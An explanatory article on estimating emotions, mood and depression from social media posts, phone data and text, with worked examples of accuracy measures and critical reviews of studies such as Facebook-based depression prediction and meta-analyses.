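# Inferring Psychological and Emotional States from Digital Traces

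## Digital traces, mental states and how accuracy is measured

A digital trace is any record that a person leaves by using a device or an online service. All of a person's traces together make up their digital footprint. Since the early 2010s, researchers, and later companies, have used these records to estimate how people feel and whether they have a mental illness. They usually use statistical software, which finds patterns associated with a state in the records of many people whose state is already known by other means, then looks for the same patterns in a new person's records.

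Digital traces include content, logs of behaviour and sensor data. Content covers what people write, photograph or film and post for others, as well as unpublished material such as private messages and chatbot conversations. Logs are by-products of using a service, and record which pages someone liked, when they posted, whom they called or how long the screen stayed on. Sensor data come from the hardware and include GPS positions, movement readings from the accelerometer and sound from the microphone. One action often leaves several traces. For example, a post sent at 3 a.m. is content, and its time stamp is a log entry. *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?* (2018), a systematic review, uses the term "behavioural residue" for traces left unintentionally, such as the time stamp, which few people think about when they choose their words for an audience.

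### Early work

Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, made the privacy question prominent. They collected the Facebook Likes, profiles and test results of more than 58,000 volunteers and predicted attributes ranging from political views to satisfaction with life. Likes were public by default at the time. The paper distinguishes the data a service records from the information anyone can predict from those data, now usually called inferred data. Kosinski and colleagues worried that such predictions can be made about large numbers of people without their consent or knowledge. Withholding a fact may not keep it private, because the model relies on other things the person revealed.

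In the same year, De Choudhury, Gamon and colleagues (2013) applied the approach to depression in *Predicting Depression via Social Media*. They recruited people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave them the CES-D, a 20-item depression questionnaire. They then collected a year of posts, more than two million in all, from 476 participants who shared a Twitter name. With a threshold of 22 points out of 60, 171 of the 476 counted as depressed, and for these people the year of posts ended on the date they said their depression had begun. The model classified about 70% of users correctly, a small gain over the 64% that would come from calling every user "not depressed". The onset dates also depended on memory. Researchers still use the same basic method of recruiting people, giving them a questionnaire, collecting their traces and training a model to connect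 the two.

The phone-based branch of the field got its name, digital phenotyping, three years later. Torous, Kiang and colleagues (2016), in *New Tools for New Research in Psychiatry*, presented a research app called Beiwe and defined the term as measuring a person's phenotype "in-situ" from one moment to the next, with the help of their phone and similar devices. A phenotype is an organism's observable characteristics, and "in situ" here means in ordinary life, outside the laboratory. They also distinguished active from passive data, as most later studies do. Active data, such as survey answers and voice samples, require the person to do something. Passive data, such as GPS traces and call logs, accumulate without any effort from the person, and collecting them is called passive sensing.

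### Four targets

Claims that software "detects emotion" or "detects depression" often conflate several things. *Ethics Sheets for AI Tasks* (2021) describes emotion recognition as an umbrella term that covers both the emotion a speaker is trying to convey and the pattern of the speaker's emotions over a long period. Suppose a user named Ines posts "So proud of my sister today!" The message expresses joy, but Ines may have felt envy while she typed it. Her mood over the past fortnight may have been low or fine, and she may or may not have depression, which is a clinical condition with its own criteria. Researchers check predictions about each of these four things against a different kind of label. A label is the answer that a model trains on and that its predictions must match.

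Emotion labels for messages come from annotators, who read the text and mark the emotions they find in it. *SemEval-2025 Task 11* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025), a competition covering more than 30 languages, defined the target as the emotion that most people would think the speaker might have felt. Annotators rated each emotion from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong), and an emotion counted as present if at least two annotators rated it 1 or more and the average exceeded 0.5. For example, if five annotators rate the anger in a sentence 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.6 and the sentence is labeled angry, but if they rate it 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.4 and it is not. A measure of the annotators' consistency ranged from 60% to over 90%, depending on the dataset. This is evidence that readers interpret a sentence similarly, but it doesn't show whether they are right about what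 the writer felt.

In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested how well others can identify the emotions in a person's social media posts. They had 123 American social media users submit 729 of their own posts and label the emotions in them, then gave the same posts to other people and to five large language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text). Agreement with the writers' labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion. The language models did better than the human readers on most emotions. The writers labelled what they believed each post expressed, which may differ from what they felt. The study therefore measures the gap between what a writer means to convey and what a reader picks up, and leaves unknown how far either is from the feeling itself.

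To learn what emotion an author feels, researchers have to ask the author, preferably at the time. Experience sampling, also called ecological momentary assessment, does this by prompting people to rate their feelings repeatedly in daily life. The ratings usually place affect, how a person feels at a given time, on two scales: valence (how pleasant the feeling is) and arousal (how activated the person is). *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues, 2026) uses such data from American service-industry workers, who answered "How are you feeling?" in an essay or a list of words and rated their own valence and arousal alongside it. These self-ratings are closer to what the writer felt than an annotator's guess, though some participants gave the same rating every time.

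Mood is a pervasive and sustained feeling that a person experiences internally, according to *Smartphone-Based Digital Phenotyping Across Health Conditions*, a review of 65 phone studies (Dumas, Hokayem and colleagues, 2026). Researchers establish mood by combining many momentary ratings over days or weeks, or by giving people one questionnaire about the whole period. The questionnaire takes less effort but depends on recall. According to Torous and colleagues, participants who recorded momentary ratings in paper diaries often filled in missed entries afterwards, which a phone can expose because it records when each answer arrived.

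Accuracy in detecting a disorder is measured against a diagnosis. De Choudhury and colleagues point out that most mental illnesses have no reliable laboratory test, so clinicians rely on what patients report, what relatives and friends describe, and a mental state examination. Researchers use a diagnostic interview as the reference, but the type of interview varies. Levis, Benedetti and colleagues (2018), in the abstracts of the *MEMTAB 2018* symposium, contrast semi-structured interviews, in which a clinician can probe and use judgement, with fully structured ones, in which a lay interviewer reads out a script. They describe the scripted version as potentially more reliable but possibly less valid.

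Interviews take time, and most studies of digital traces use a questionnaire instead. Of the 65 phone studies that Dumas and colleagues reviewed, 41 used clinical rating scales, 18 used experience sampling and only 9 used diagnoses confirmed by a clinician (some used more than one). The most common scale for depression is the PHQ-9. Respondents rate how often each of nine symptoms has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), for a total between 0 and 27. The usual cut-off for possible depression is a total of 10 or more. According to *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* (2025), this cut-off correctly classifies 85% of people with depression and 85% of people without it, as judged by a semi-structured interview. In pooled data on 44,503 people, *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening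 Tool* (2024) reports an average score of 13 for people with major depression and 4 for people without it, but scores vary widely within both groups and the two overlap.

Even if a model trained on the PHQ-9 reproduced everyone's result perfectly, by the figures above it would still miss about 15% of people with depression and wrongly flag about 15% of people without it, because the questionnaire itself makes those errors.

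No existing instrument, such as a heart-rate sensor or a camera on the face, can measure a feeling directly and replace asking people what they feel. *Measuring the intensity of emotions* (2024) gives two reasons. No bodily or behavioural indicator distinguishes the kinds and strengths of emotion as finely as people's own reports do. More fundamentally, the main criterion for whether someone has an emotion is that person's experience, which nobody else can access directly. A pulse reading counts as a sign of fear only because frightened people have reported being frightened. Every other measure of feeling therefore depends on self-report, even though self-report has faults of its own. *Multimodal prediction of trait emotional intelligence* lists among them the wish to give a socially acceptable answer and a lack of emotional self-awareness.

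### From records to a decision

Suppose Ines lets an app read her phone logs and public posts for two weeks. It collects a few dozen posts, thousands of GPS points, a call log and a list of times when the screen went on and off. Models can do little with these raw records, so the software first turns them into features, which are numbers that summarise behaviour. It might count the places where Ines spent time, her incoming calls per day, her minutes of screen use between midnight and 6 a.m., and the share of her words that are "I" or "me". De Choudhury and colleagues described each Twitter user with 188 such numbers. Every feature relies on a guess about what behaviour means. For example, Dumas and colleagues cite a study that treated frequent screen activity between midnight and 6 a.m. as a sign of poor sleep, which would be wrong for people who work night shifts.

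The next step uses a model that its developers trained on earlier users who had filled in the PHQ-9. Training gave each feature a weight according to how well it helped to reproduce those users' scores. The model combines Ines's features with these weights and predicts a PHQ-9 score of 10. This is a user-level prediction, which is about a whole person, rather than a post-level prediction about a single message.

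The company behind the app decides how to use the predicted scores. It sends everyone with a predicted score of 10 or more a message suggesting that they see a doctor, and Ines gets one. She then fills in the actual PHQ-9 and scores 8, below the cut-off, so by the questionnaire the flag was a mistake. Only an interview could settle whether the questionnaire is right about her, and no one has found out how she felt about her sister.

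### Measuring accuracy

Measuring a model's accuracy requires a group of people with known labels, who should not be in its training data. Kosinski and colleagues and De Choudhury and colleagues both used ten-fold cross-validation, in which researchers split the sample into ten parts, train the model on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until each part has served as the test. The example below uses Ines and four other invented users.

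| User | Actual PHQ-9 score | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|
| Omar | 2 | 6 |
| Lena | 5 | 4 |
| Ines | 8 | 10 |
| Paul | 12 | 8 |
| Ruth | 18 | 12 |

**Correlation (r)** is 0 when predictions bear no relation to the true scores, 1 when they track them perfectly, and negative when the two run in opposite directions. In the table, the actual scores average 9 and the predictions average 8. Multiplying each person's actual score minus 9 by their prediction minus 8, then adding up the products, gives 64. The squared differences add up to 156 for the actual scores and 40 for the predictions, so r is 64 divided by the square root of 156 × 40, or about 0.81. Real results are usually far lower; Kosinski and colleagues reached 0.17 for life satisfaction.

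Correlation between users can be high even when a model misses changes within each user. If Ruth is always gloomier than Omar, a model that has learned only this will rank the two correctly every day but fail to detect that Omar is having a terrible week. Hryhoryeva and colleagues therefore report results on a measure that combines correlation between users with correlation within each user's entries. The within-user correlation is the relevant one for an app that follows one person over time.

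**R-squared** is the share of the variation in the true scores that the model explains. The squared prediction errors in the table add up to 73, while guessing the average score of 9 for everyone would give 156. R-squared is therefore 1 − 73/156, or about 0.53. People often square r instead, which would give 0.66 here, but this ignores predictions that are systematically too high or too low. Adding 10 points to every prediction in the table leaves r at 0.81, because the pattern is the same, but lowers R-squared to about −2, which means the model does much worse than guessing the average.

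**AUC**, the area under the curve, applies when the label is yes or no. It is the chance that the model gives a random affected person a higher score than a random unaffected one, so guessing gives 0.5. If the condition is a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more, Paul and Ruth have it and the other three do not, which makes six pairs of one affected and one unaffected person. The model scores the affected person higher in every pair except Paul and Ines, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. This means that the model ranks 83% of the pairs correctly, not that it classifies 83% of people correctly. Each pair is known to contain exactly one affected person, but an app has no such information about its users.

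**Sensitivity and specificity** depend on the chosen cut-off. Sensitivity is the share of affected people whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of unaffected people whom it does not flag. If the app flags predicted scores of 10 or more, it catches Ruth but misses Paul, for a sensitivity of 1/2. It correctly ignores Omar and Lena but flags Ines, for a specificity of 2/3. A cut-off of 11 would no longer flag Ines, which would raise specificity to 3/3, but it would still miss Paul. A cut-off of 8 would catch both Paul and Ruth but would flag Ines again. The AUC is the same at every cut-off because moving the cut-off does not change anyone's rank.

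The same trade-off appears with the PHQ-9 itself. *The validity and reliability of the PHQ-9 on screening of depression*, a study of neurology patients, found an AUC of 0.90. With a cut-off of 5, sensitivity was 91% and specificity 77%. With a cut-off of 10, sensitivity fell to 54% and specificity rose to 94%. Pooled data for the PHQ-9 show a sensitivity of 85% at the same cut-off of 10, so accuracy measured in one group of people may not hold in another, even before considering how common the condition is among those tested.

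## Momentary emotion in written posts

Most psychological studies of emotion in text count words. The usual tool, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), has lists of words that its developers judged to express positive emotion, negative emotion, anxiety, anger or sadness, and it calculates the percentage of a text's words that appear on each list. *Using Social Media Data to Capture Emotions Before and During COVID-19* (Metzler, Pellert and Garcia, 2022), a chapter of that year's World Happiness Report, gives two example tweets. One has 25 words, including one on the anxiety list, and scores 4% for anxiety; the other has 16 words, including two on the sadness list, and scores 12.5% for sadness. Because tweets are so short, some researchers instead count how many contain at least one listed word. LIWC largely ignores word order, so "not happy" still adds to the positive score. Two similar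 programs, SentiStrength and VADER, give stronger words more weight and have rules for negation, "very" and exclamation marks.

A trained classifier learns its own rules. Developers first train a neural network on a large amount of ordinary text, for example by hiding words and having it predict them from the surrounding words. They then train it further on posts that annotators have labelled with emotions. Given a new post, the classifier outputs a score for each label. It can use context that a word list cannot, but its errors are harder to find because its choice of a label such as "fear" is hard to explain. With LIWC, anyone can look up which words produced a score.

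Large language models need no emotion-specific training. Instead, the researcher writes instructions and usually adds some labelled examples. Hryhoryeva and colleagues gave a model up to 20 examples and asked it to describe each new text with one of 15 phrases, such as "somewhat sad" or "lively, enthusiastic". A fixed table then converted the phrase into numbers for valence and arousal.

### Scoring one sentence

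Li and colleagues point out that "I love morning classes" could express joy or annoyance. Suppose Ines posts it, and her previous post was "8 a.m. statistics, third day running".

LIWC counts "love" as a positive word, so the four-word sentence scores 25% for positive emotion and 0% for negative emotion, whether or not Ines is being sarcastic. A classifier that scores the sentence by itself would probably label it joy too, since most people who write "I love" mean it, and its training posts would reflect that. It could learn to recognise the sarcastic version only if annotators had labelled enough posts like it as complaints. A language model given only the sentence has the same problem. Given the previous post as well, it can connect the remark to the early statistics lectures and label it annoyance. That is the best guess of the three, but it would be wrong if Ines enjoys early statistics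 lectures.

The methods also disagree on large collections of text. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compared sentiment scores from seven language models with a traditional dictionary score. The models' scores correlated at 0.85 with one another, but their average correlated at only 0.29 with the dictionary score. The comparison also covered topics such as corporate culture and climate-change exposure, so the exact figures may not hold for personal posts. The models' agreement does not show that they are right, because models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes.

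### Word counts and reported feelings

LIWC scores have mostly agreed poorly with people's own accounts of their feelings. In 2015, researchers compared the emotion words in the posts of 515 Facebook users and 448 Twitter users with their scores on a standard questionnaire, the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule. The correlations were only about 0.1 to 0.2, so word counts explained at most about 4% of the variation in questionnaire scores. The results changed little when the researchers counted posts from different periods around the questionnaire, or included only people who reported often expressing emotions on social media.

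That questionnaire measured how people generally feel, so word counts might still follow feelings from hour to hour. Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019), in *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window*, tested this in four experience-sampling studies with a total of 311 young adults. Participants' reports of how they felt during the day did not predict the emotion words in their Facebook posts, or vice versa. But when human judges rated how emotional the same posts were, their ratings predicted how the writers felt in every analysis, so the posts contained information about feelings that the word counts missed.

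*The Language of Well-Being*, a study of students at Washington University in St. Louis, found much the same pattern in speech. Participants wore a device that recorded 30 seconds of sound every nine and a half minutes, and four times a day they rated their positive and negative emotion over the past hour. Research assistants transcribed the recordings. The main analysis covered 185 students and 1,579 three-hour windows, averaging 177 transcribed words per window. None of LIWC's five emotion scores tracked a student's changes in mood from one window to the next. The sample was large enough to detect effects as weak as about 0.11 or 0.12 on a scale comparable to a correlation.

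Other research assistants listened to the recordings and rated how the students seemed to feel. On the same scale, their ratings tracked the students' own at 0.37 for positive emotion and 0.16 for negative emotion. The listeners had a slight advantage because they could hear tone of voice, which a transcript loses. But the number of words a student spoke, a much cruder measure, also tracked positive emotion better than the emotion lists did, at 0.20. *The Language of Well-Being* concerns conversation, and LIWC might do better on some kinds of writing, but the paper's result is consistent with the Facebook result.

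One problem is that listed words often have other meanings. "Great" is on the positive list, but it also appears in "it was a great disaster". In an earlier study cited in *The Language of Well-Being*, three people read 1,000 uses of LIWC emotion words in their original sentences and judged that about 30% did not carry the intended emotion. Removing the most ambiguous words cut these errors by about 23%, but more than a fifth of the matches were still wrong.

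### Why words and feelings come apart

Even a program that interpreted every sentence correctly would sometimes be wrong about the writer's feelings.

Users write posts for an audience. Metzler and colleagues suggest that people may use positive words to bond with others or reassure them, perhaps most of all when things are going badly. Ines's post about being proud of her sister serves that purpose whether or not she feels envious. Many users also want to appear cheerful, witty or calm. Self-presentation weakens the link between how pleasant a post sounds and how its author feels, but some link remains, since judges in the Facebook studies could still infer authors' feelings from their posts to some extent.

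The setting shapes the language too. *GenAI-DBT* (2026) reports a small randomised trial of a chatbot that taught mindfulness skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, a form of psychotherapy. Participants who used it shifted towards more positive language than those who used a general chatbot, but self-reported mood did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants rated their mood by quickly choosing an emoji, which may have missed a small improvement. People may also pick up a therapy chatbot's way of talking without feeling any better.

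People also choose when to write, so a score built from their posts describes only the moments when they felt like posting. *The Language of Well-Being* found that students whose speech was recorded were happier, on average, when they spoke enough for their speech to be analysed. Their positive emotion averaged 3.62 out of 5 in mood reports from those moments, compared with 3.46 across all reports. On social media the bias might run the other way, since some people post when they are alone and in a low mood.

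Both software and human readers misread irony, particularly readers who don't know the writer. Other posts report somebody else's feelings ("my mum is heartbroken") or recall a past feeling, and counting emotion words attributes all of these to the author's present mood. Some writers feel strongly but show hardly any sign of it in the post. One participant in the study by Li and colleagues introduced a pet dove named Toki with a smiley and its species, and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism. Other participants used plainly emotional language but labelled their posts "neutral".

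### Language models and self-ratings

Human judges could recognize moods in Facebook posts that LIWC missed, so a program that reads more like a person should also do better than LIWC. Two recent relevant tests differ mainly in the kind of text they used.

The first used the service-industry workers' self-rated essays and word lists. These data appear to come from a research project on unhealthy drinking, described in *Evaluation of LLMs-based Hidden States as Author Representations* (2025), in which workers wrote about how they felt up to three times a day for two weeks at a time. Hryhoryeva and colleagues used OpenAI's language model GPT-5 to win a 2026 competition based on these data. On the competition's combined measure, they reached a correlation of 0.667 for valence and 0.554 for arousal, compared with 0.557 and 0.299 for the organisers' baseline, an older language model with a simple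 statistical layer on top.

Noor, Latif and colleagues (2026), in *From Affect Prediction to Affect Forecasting*, used the same data and separately reported the measure's two parts, between-user and within-user correlation. The table gives both correlations for valence.

| Method | Telling people apart | Following one person over time |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the person's last three ratings, ignoring the text | 0.84 | −0.09 |
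| Word weights learned from the data | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Small neural language model, text only | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Similar model with information about the writer | 0.72 | 0.59 |

The top row shows the same pattern as the Ruth and Omar example, but in real data. A method that doesn't use the text ranks people best, because their earlier ratings already show who is gloomier, but it fails to track anyone's changes from day to day, for which the text is essential. A within-person correlation of almost 0.6 is also far higher than any LIWC achieved on Facebook posts or recorded speech.

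Much of that improvement probably comes from the text. The workers were answering "How are you feeling?", and about half of the entries were lists of feelings. An entry such as "sad, tired, lonely" leaves a model little to infer. The second row of the table supports this reading, since a model that only adds up word weights reaches 0.45. Unlike LIWC, it learns its weights from the workers' own ratings, but it still ignores most of the context. On the combined score for valence, the best of Noor and colleagues' small models matched GPT-5, at 0.670. Since the much larger model did no better, the limit may lie in the texts and the ratings.

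Ratings can also reflect how a person uses the scale. One worker listed "Happy, Excited, Motivation, Energy, Mindful" and rated the pleasantness of the moment 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, the neutral midpoint. A model predicted 4 without seeing this worker's earlier entries, but 2 when its instructions included them, because the worker regularly chose 2 while writing cheerful words. The model had learned how this worker uses the scale, which is necessary for a good score but different from detecting happiness.

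The models were least accurate at the extremes. On a scale from 0 to 2, Noor and colleagues found an average error of 0.29 for moderate arousal and 0.80 for high arousal. High arousal was rare in the data, so the model learned to predict values near the middle. Errors were also larger for strongly unpleasant feelings than for neutral or pleasant ones. This is a drawback for detecting distress, where accuracy on strong, unpleasant feelings matters most.

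Text helps surprisingly little with the separate problem of predicting how a person's mood will change next. A simple formula using only the person's latest rating reached a correlation of 0.615 with the next change in valence, while a model using only the latest text reached 0.290. Much of the formula's success is probably due to the limits of the scale, because someone at the bottom can only stay there or move up. Adding the text to the latest rating lowered the correlation to 0.430, presumably because the extra detail led the model to learn chance patterns in a small training set. The test had only 46 people, too few to separate methods with similar scores, but the formula's lead was wide.

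The second test, by Li and colleagues, used ordinary social media posts. Readers and language models chose among 27 emotions and "neutral", and the researchers compared their choices with the post authors' labels using an F1 score. This score is high only if a reader finds most of the emotions the author marked and adds few wrong ones, and a perfect match scores 1. The models averaged 0.40, readers who shared the author's age group, gender and race averaged 0.32, and readers who differed on at least two of these averaged 0.28. About 38% of the emotions chosen by the models and by the readers of similar background were correct, averaged across emotions, but the models found half of the emotions that authors had marked, while those readers found 29%. Telling the models the author's age, gender and race barely helped.

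These scores look poor compared with the success of the judges who rated Facebook posts, but rating how positive a post sounds is much easier than separating joy from excitement and optimism. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may well do better.

Software estimates now agree more closely with self-reports, most clearly when people write about their feelings because someone asked. For unprompted posts, the evidence supports only the claim that language models now read the emotions writers meant to express somewhat better than strangers do. A fair test would pair ordinary posts with ratings the writers gave at the moment of posting, as the Facebook studies did, and score the posts with a current model. The results above give some reason to expect the model to beat LIWC, but little reason to expect it to match the 0.6 from the workers' essays.

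### Averages over many people

Researchers have also used social media to track the mood of whole countries, where even crude scores can work. Metzler and colleagues compared 1.54 billion tweets from the United Kingdom with a weekly YouGov survey in which about 2,000 people reported their feelings over the past week. They published their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance and used part of the study period to test predictions made before the tweets were written. Sadness and anxiety in the tweets rose and fell with the survey results in both parts of the study period, and for these emotions LIWC usually did about as well as a neural classifier.

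Their Austrian study covered a shorter period, with a closer match between the people posting and the people surveyed. Over three weeks, visitors to the website of the newspaper *Der Standard* gave 268,128 answers about whether they had felt rather positive or rather negative the previous day. The researchers scored about 25,000 posts a day from the newspaper's discussion forum, combining LIWC with a classifier. The daily scores correlated with the survey at 0.93 and explained 70% of the variation in day-to-day changes. Austrian tweets correlated with the survey at 0.63 on the same day and at 0.90 one day later, perhaps because news took a day to spread from the newspaper to Twitter.

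The average mood score of many posts can track national mood even when each score is a very poor measure of its author's mood, because individual errors cancel out. Suppose that national mood accounts for one part of the variance in single-post scores, and that everything else (jokes, private events, misread words) accounts for 400 parts. The correlation between one post's score and national mood is then 1/√(1 + 400), or about 0.05. Averaging N unrelated posts divides the irrelevant variance by N and leaves the shared part unchanged, so the correlation becomes 1/√(1 + 400/N). With 10,000 posts it is 0.98, although each score is no more informative about its author than before.

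Some posts that mislead software about an individual's mood may help it measure a whole country's. A post about a heartbroken mother is an error in a measure of the daughter's mood, but it adds information about the country, because it reflects the mother's mood and she may never post herself. Metzler and colleagues suggest this as one reason why the tweets matched the surveys although Twitter users are not representative of the population. They also suggest that different groups may react to a crisis in similar ways. Both surveys covered the COVID-19 pandemic, when many people's emotions changed a lot and in the same direction, and the British correlations were highest when emotions varied most. The Austrian correlation of 0.93 is based on three weeks of daily data, which is only about 20 points from a single lockdown, so it could easily be lower in a quieter month.

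Averaging doesn't remove errors that many posts share. Metzler and colleagues found that anxiety words jumped in the United States during the Super Bowl, when people were excited about football. In the Austrian forum, LIWC's negative list had a correlation of 0.03 with the share of people reporting positive feelings, whereas a working measure would have had a strong negative correlation. In the United Kingdom, LIWC's positive list had no significant relationship with self-reported happiness in the prediction period. The list includes words such as "handsome", "yummy" and "bonus", which people use in any mood. Kross and colleagues found a similar problem when they simulated larger samples of Facebook data. With enough observations, word counts and feelings became significantly related, but in three of their six models the relationship ran in the wrong direction.

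The chapter's largest application is a count of emotional words in 8.3 billion tweets from 18 countries in the first weeks of the pandemic. At their peaks, tweets with anxiety words were between 20% and 96% above the 2019 average, and the rise was larger where cases grew faster. That finding is fairly credible because the British survey supports the list of anxiety words. Positive words stayed within about 5% of their usual level. This might mean that people found things to be glad about in lockdown, or equally that the positive list barely responds to happiness, as in the British data.

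## Depression and suicide risk in written posts

Averaging posts also helps when assessing a single person. One post is weak evidence of its author's mood, but depression lasts for weeks or months, and someone who posts often may write hundreds of messages in that time. Software can pool these messages and look for a persistent pattern. Researchers can then check the result against doctors' recorded diagnoses, a firmer standard than they have for passing emotions.

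### Facebook posts and medical records

Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records*, used depression diagnoses from patients' medical records as labels. Over 26 months they approached 11,224 patients in the emergency department of a large urban US hospital. Of these, 2,903 agreed to share their social media data and medical records, but only 1,175 managed to log in to Facebook. The researchers downloaded up to six years of those patients' posts.

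The researchers counted patients as depressed if their medical records contained either of two diagnosis codes for depression, and 176 patients met this definition. The analysis used only posts these patients had written before the date of the first code. Otherwise the model could have succeeded by spotting people who wrote about their diagnosis or treatment. Of the 176 patients, 49 had posted nothing before that date, and only 114 had written the required 500 words.

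For each of the 114 patients with a depression code, the researchers randomly picked five patients with no recorded depression and cut off their posts at the same date as that patient's. After one exclusion, this left 683 people. One in six had a depression code, a proportion meant to resemble that in the general population.

The researchers then measured how often each person used each of 5,381 common words and two-word phrases. Topic modelling grouped words that tend to occur in the same posts into 200 topics, one of which contained "tears", "cry" and "pain". A regression model weighted these features and combined them into a probability of depression. The researchers tested the model by ten-fold cross-validation, keeping each depressed patient in the same fold as their five comparison patients.

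The AUC was 0.69, mostly because of the words themselves. Post length and frequency alone gave an AUC of 0.59, demographics 0.57, and the time of day and day of the week only 0.54. Adding any of these to the language model barely improved it.

To find out how early the signal appears, Eichstaedt and colleagues studied the 307 patients who had written something in each of seven six-month windows. Posts from the six months just before the first recorded diagnosis of depression gave an AUC of 0.72. A window that ended three months before the diagnosis gave 0.62, still better than chance. The rise in accuracy as the diagnosis approaches suggests that the signal is real. But a doctor may first record depression long after it begins, so the model may have detected existing, unrecorded depression. That would be useful for screening, but it is different from forecasting an illness. The estimates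 are rough because only 56 of the 307 patients were depressed.

The patients who later received a depression code used "I", "me" and "my" more often. They also wrote more about sadness, loneliness ("miss", "much", "baby") and hostility ("hate", "ugh"). One of the topics most strongly associated with a later code was medical ("hospital", "pain", "surgery"). Eichstaedt and colleagues note that depressed people visit emergency departments more often. Frequent visits also give doctors more chances to enter a code, so the model may partly detect contact with hospitals. Each marker was weak by itself, with an association of 0.20 for the medical topic and 0.19 for "I" words on a scale comparable to a correlation.

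Eichstaedt and colleagues concluded that their Facebook model was about as accurate as screening questionnaires, based on an earlier study of 1,551 older adults that compared questionnaire results with diagnosis codes in insurance claims. The Facebook patients were younger, 30 on average. Diagnosis codes also miss many cases of depression because doctors do, so a questionnaire that correctly identifies an undiagnosed person counts as wrong. The same problem affects the Facebook model, since some of its false alarms may have been people with undiagnosed depression. The model agrees with medical records about as well as questionnaires do, but nobody has shown that it detects depression as well as they do.

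The result also depends on who was in the sample. The researchers removed 40 people with related conditions, such as bipolar disorder or recurrent depression, from the pool of possible comparison patients, along with 36 who took antidepressants without a depression code. A real screening programme would include such people, and they are probably the hardest to classify. The final sample was also 77% female and 70% Black, and racial differences in how depression shows in language limit how well the result applies to other groups.

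### Pooled results

Meta-analyses, which combine many studies into one estimate, report much stronger results. *Text-Based Depression Prediction on Social Media Using Machine Learning* (Phiri, Makowa and colleagues, 2025) pooled 36 studies published up to August 2023 and found a correlation of 0.63 between social media texts and depression. *AI in the Wild* (Tang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 67 studies from 2022 to early 2025 and reported a correlation of about 0.80. *Text-Based Depression Estimation Using Machine Learning With Standard Labels* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) accepted only studies with labels from a clinician's diagnosis or the PHQ-9, and found a pooled correlation of 0.605 across 15 models from 11 studies. Converted to a correlation in the same way, the AUC of 0.69 from Facebook posts is only about 0.33.

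One reason for the gap is that most studies set an easier task. Of those Tang and colleagues reviewed, 79% classified single posts. The average correlation was 0.75 for models that judged whether a post showed depression, 0.53 for models that judged whether a user was depressed, and 0.25 for models that estimated how severe a user's depression was. A correlation of 0.25 corresponds to about 6% of the variation in severity. The headline figure of 0.80 is higher than all three averages and probably comes from a different selection of models, because Tang and colleagues estimated it using a procedure that takes the best system from each study.

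When a study compared several algorithms, Phiri and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues used the result from the best one. This tends to inflate a pooled figure, because the best result in a small study is often partly luck. Only 27.4% of the model entries in the review by Tang and colleagues gave enough detail to calculate a correlation, and Phiri and colleagues had to drop 90 studies because of missing information. Results also vary so much between studies that Zhang and colleagues estimate the correlation in a new study could fall anywhere between 0.14 and 0.85.

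### How accuracy becomes a correlation

Few of the original studies reported a correlation, because most models answer yes or no. The reviewers therefore calculated one from the reported sensitivity and specificity (or from the AUC). Suppose that a model catches 80% of depressed people and correctly clears 80% of the others. The odds of a flag are 80 to 20 for a depressed person and 20 to 80 for anyone else, so the odds ratio is 4 divided by 1/4, or 16. Multiplying the natural logarithm of 16 by √3/π gives d, the distance between the two groups in standard deviations, which is about 1.53 here. The last step is usually

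r = d / √(d² + 4)

which gives 0.61. A pooled correlation of about 0.6 therefore means roughly 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, which sounds less impressive to most people who know how rarely correlations in psychology exceed 0.5.

The 4 in the formula is correct only if half of the people tested are depressed. If the depressed share is p, the number should be 1/(p(1 − p)), which is about 11 when one person in ten is depressed. The correlation then falls to 0.42, although the model's error rates are the same. Many studies recruit nearly equal groups. For example, Reece, Reagan and colleagues (2017), in *Forecasting the onset and course of mental illness with Twitter data*, compared 105 depressed users with 99 healthy ones. For the same error rates, a correlation from such a sample is higher than one from the general population, where depressed people are a minority.

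The largest study in the review by Zhang and colleagues tested 749 people, of whom 9% were depressed, and its model had a sensitivity of 57% and a specificity of 77%. The formula that assumes equal numbers of depressed and non-depressed people gives a correlation of 0.38, but a calculation with the true shares gives about 0.23. Zhang and colleagues report no correlation below 0.29 for any model, so they evidently used the equal-groups formula.

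Accuracy is misleading when few people in a sample are depressed. In *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning*, Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues list a study of emails from cancer patients in which 127 of 4,070 cases were depressed. The model was 92.5% accurate, but it caught only 13% of the depressed cases and had an AUC of 0.54. Labeling every case as not depressed would have been 97% accurate. Across the studies Fisher and colleagues pooled, accuracy averaged 0.80. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 0.71, though they could calculate it for fewer studies.

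### Talk about depression

These calculations assume that the labels are correct, but most labels in this field are doubtful. Tang and colleagues found that 76.5% came from human annotation, in which people tagged the mood of a text or relied on tags from the forum where it appeared. Another 5.9% came from users who had announced a diagnosis, 10.3% from questionnaires, and only 7.4% from clinicians or medical records.

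Omar and Ruth, from the earlier example, scored 2 and 18 on the PHQ-9. Omar volunteers for a mental health charity and often posts messages like "Depression is an illness, check on your friends." Ruth posts that she skipped football again and that her phone battery is dying. A researcher who cannot give them a questionnaire labels everyone who uses the word "depression" as depressed, which puts Omar in the depressed group and Ruth in the healthy group. A model trained on thousands of users labelled this way learns that "depression", "illness" and "therapy" are strong signs of depression. When the researcher tests it on new users labelled by the same rule, it flags people like Omar and passes over people like Ruth, and both decisions count as correct. The model can score close to perfect even though it has learned only to recognise people who talk about depression.

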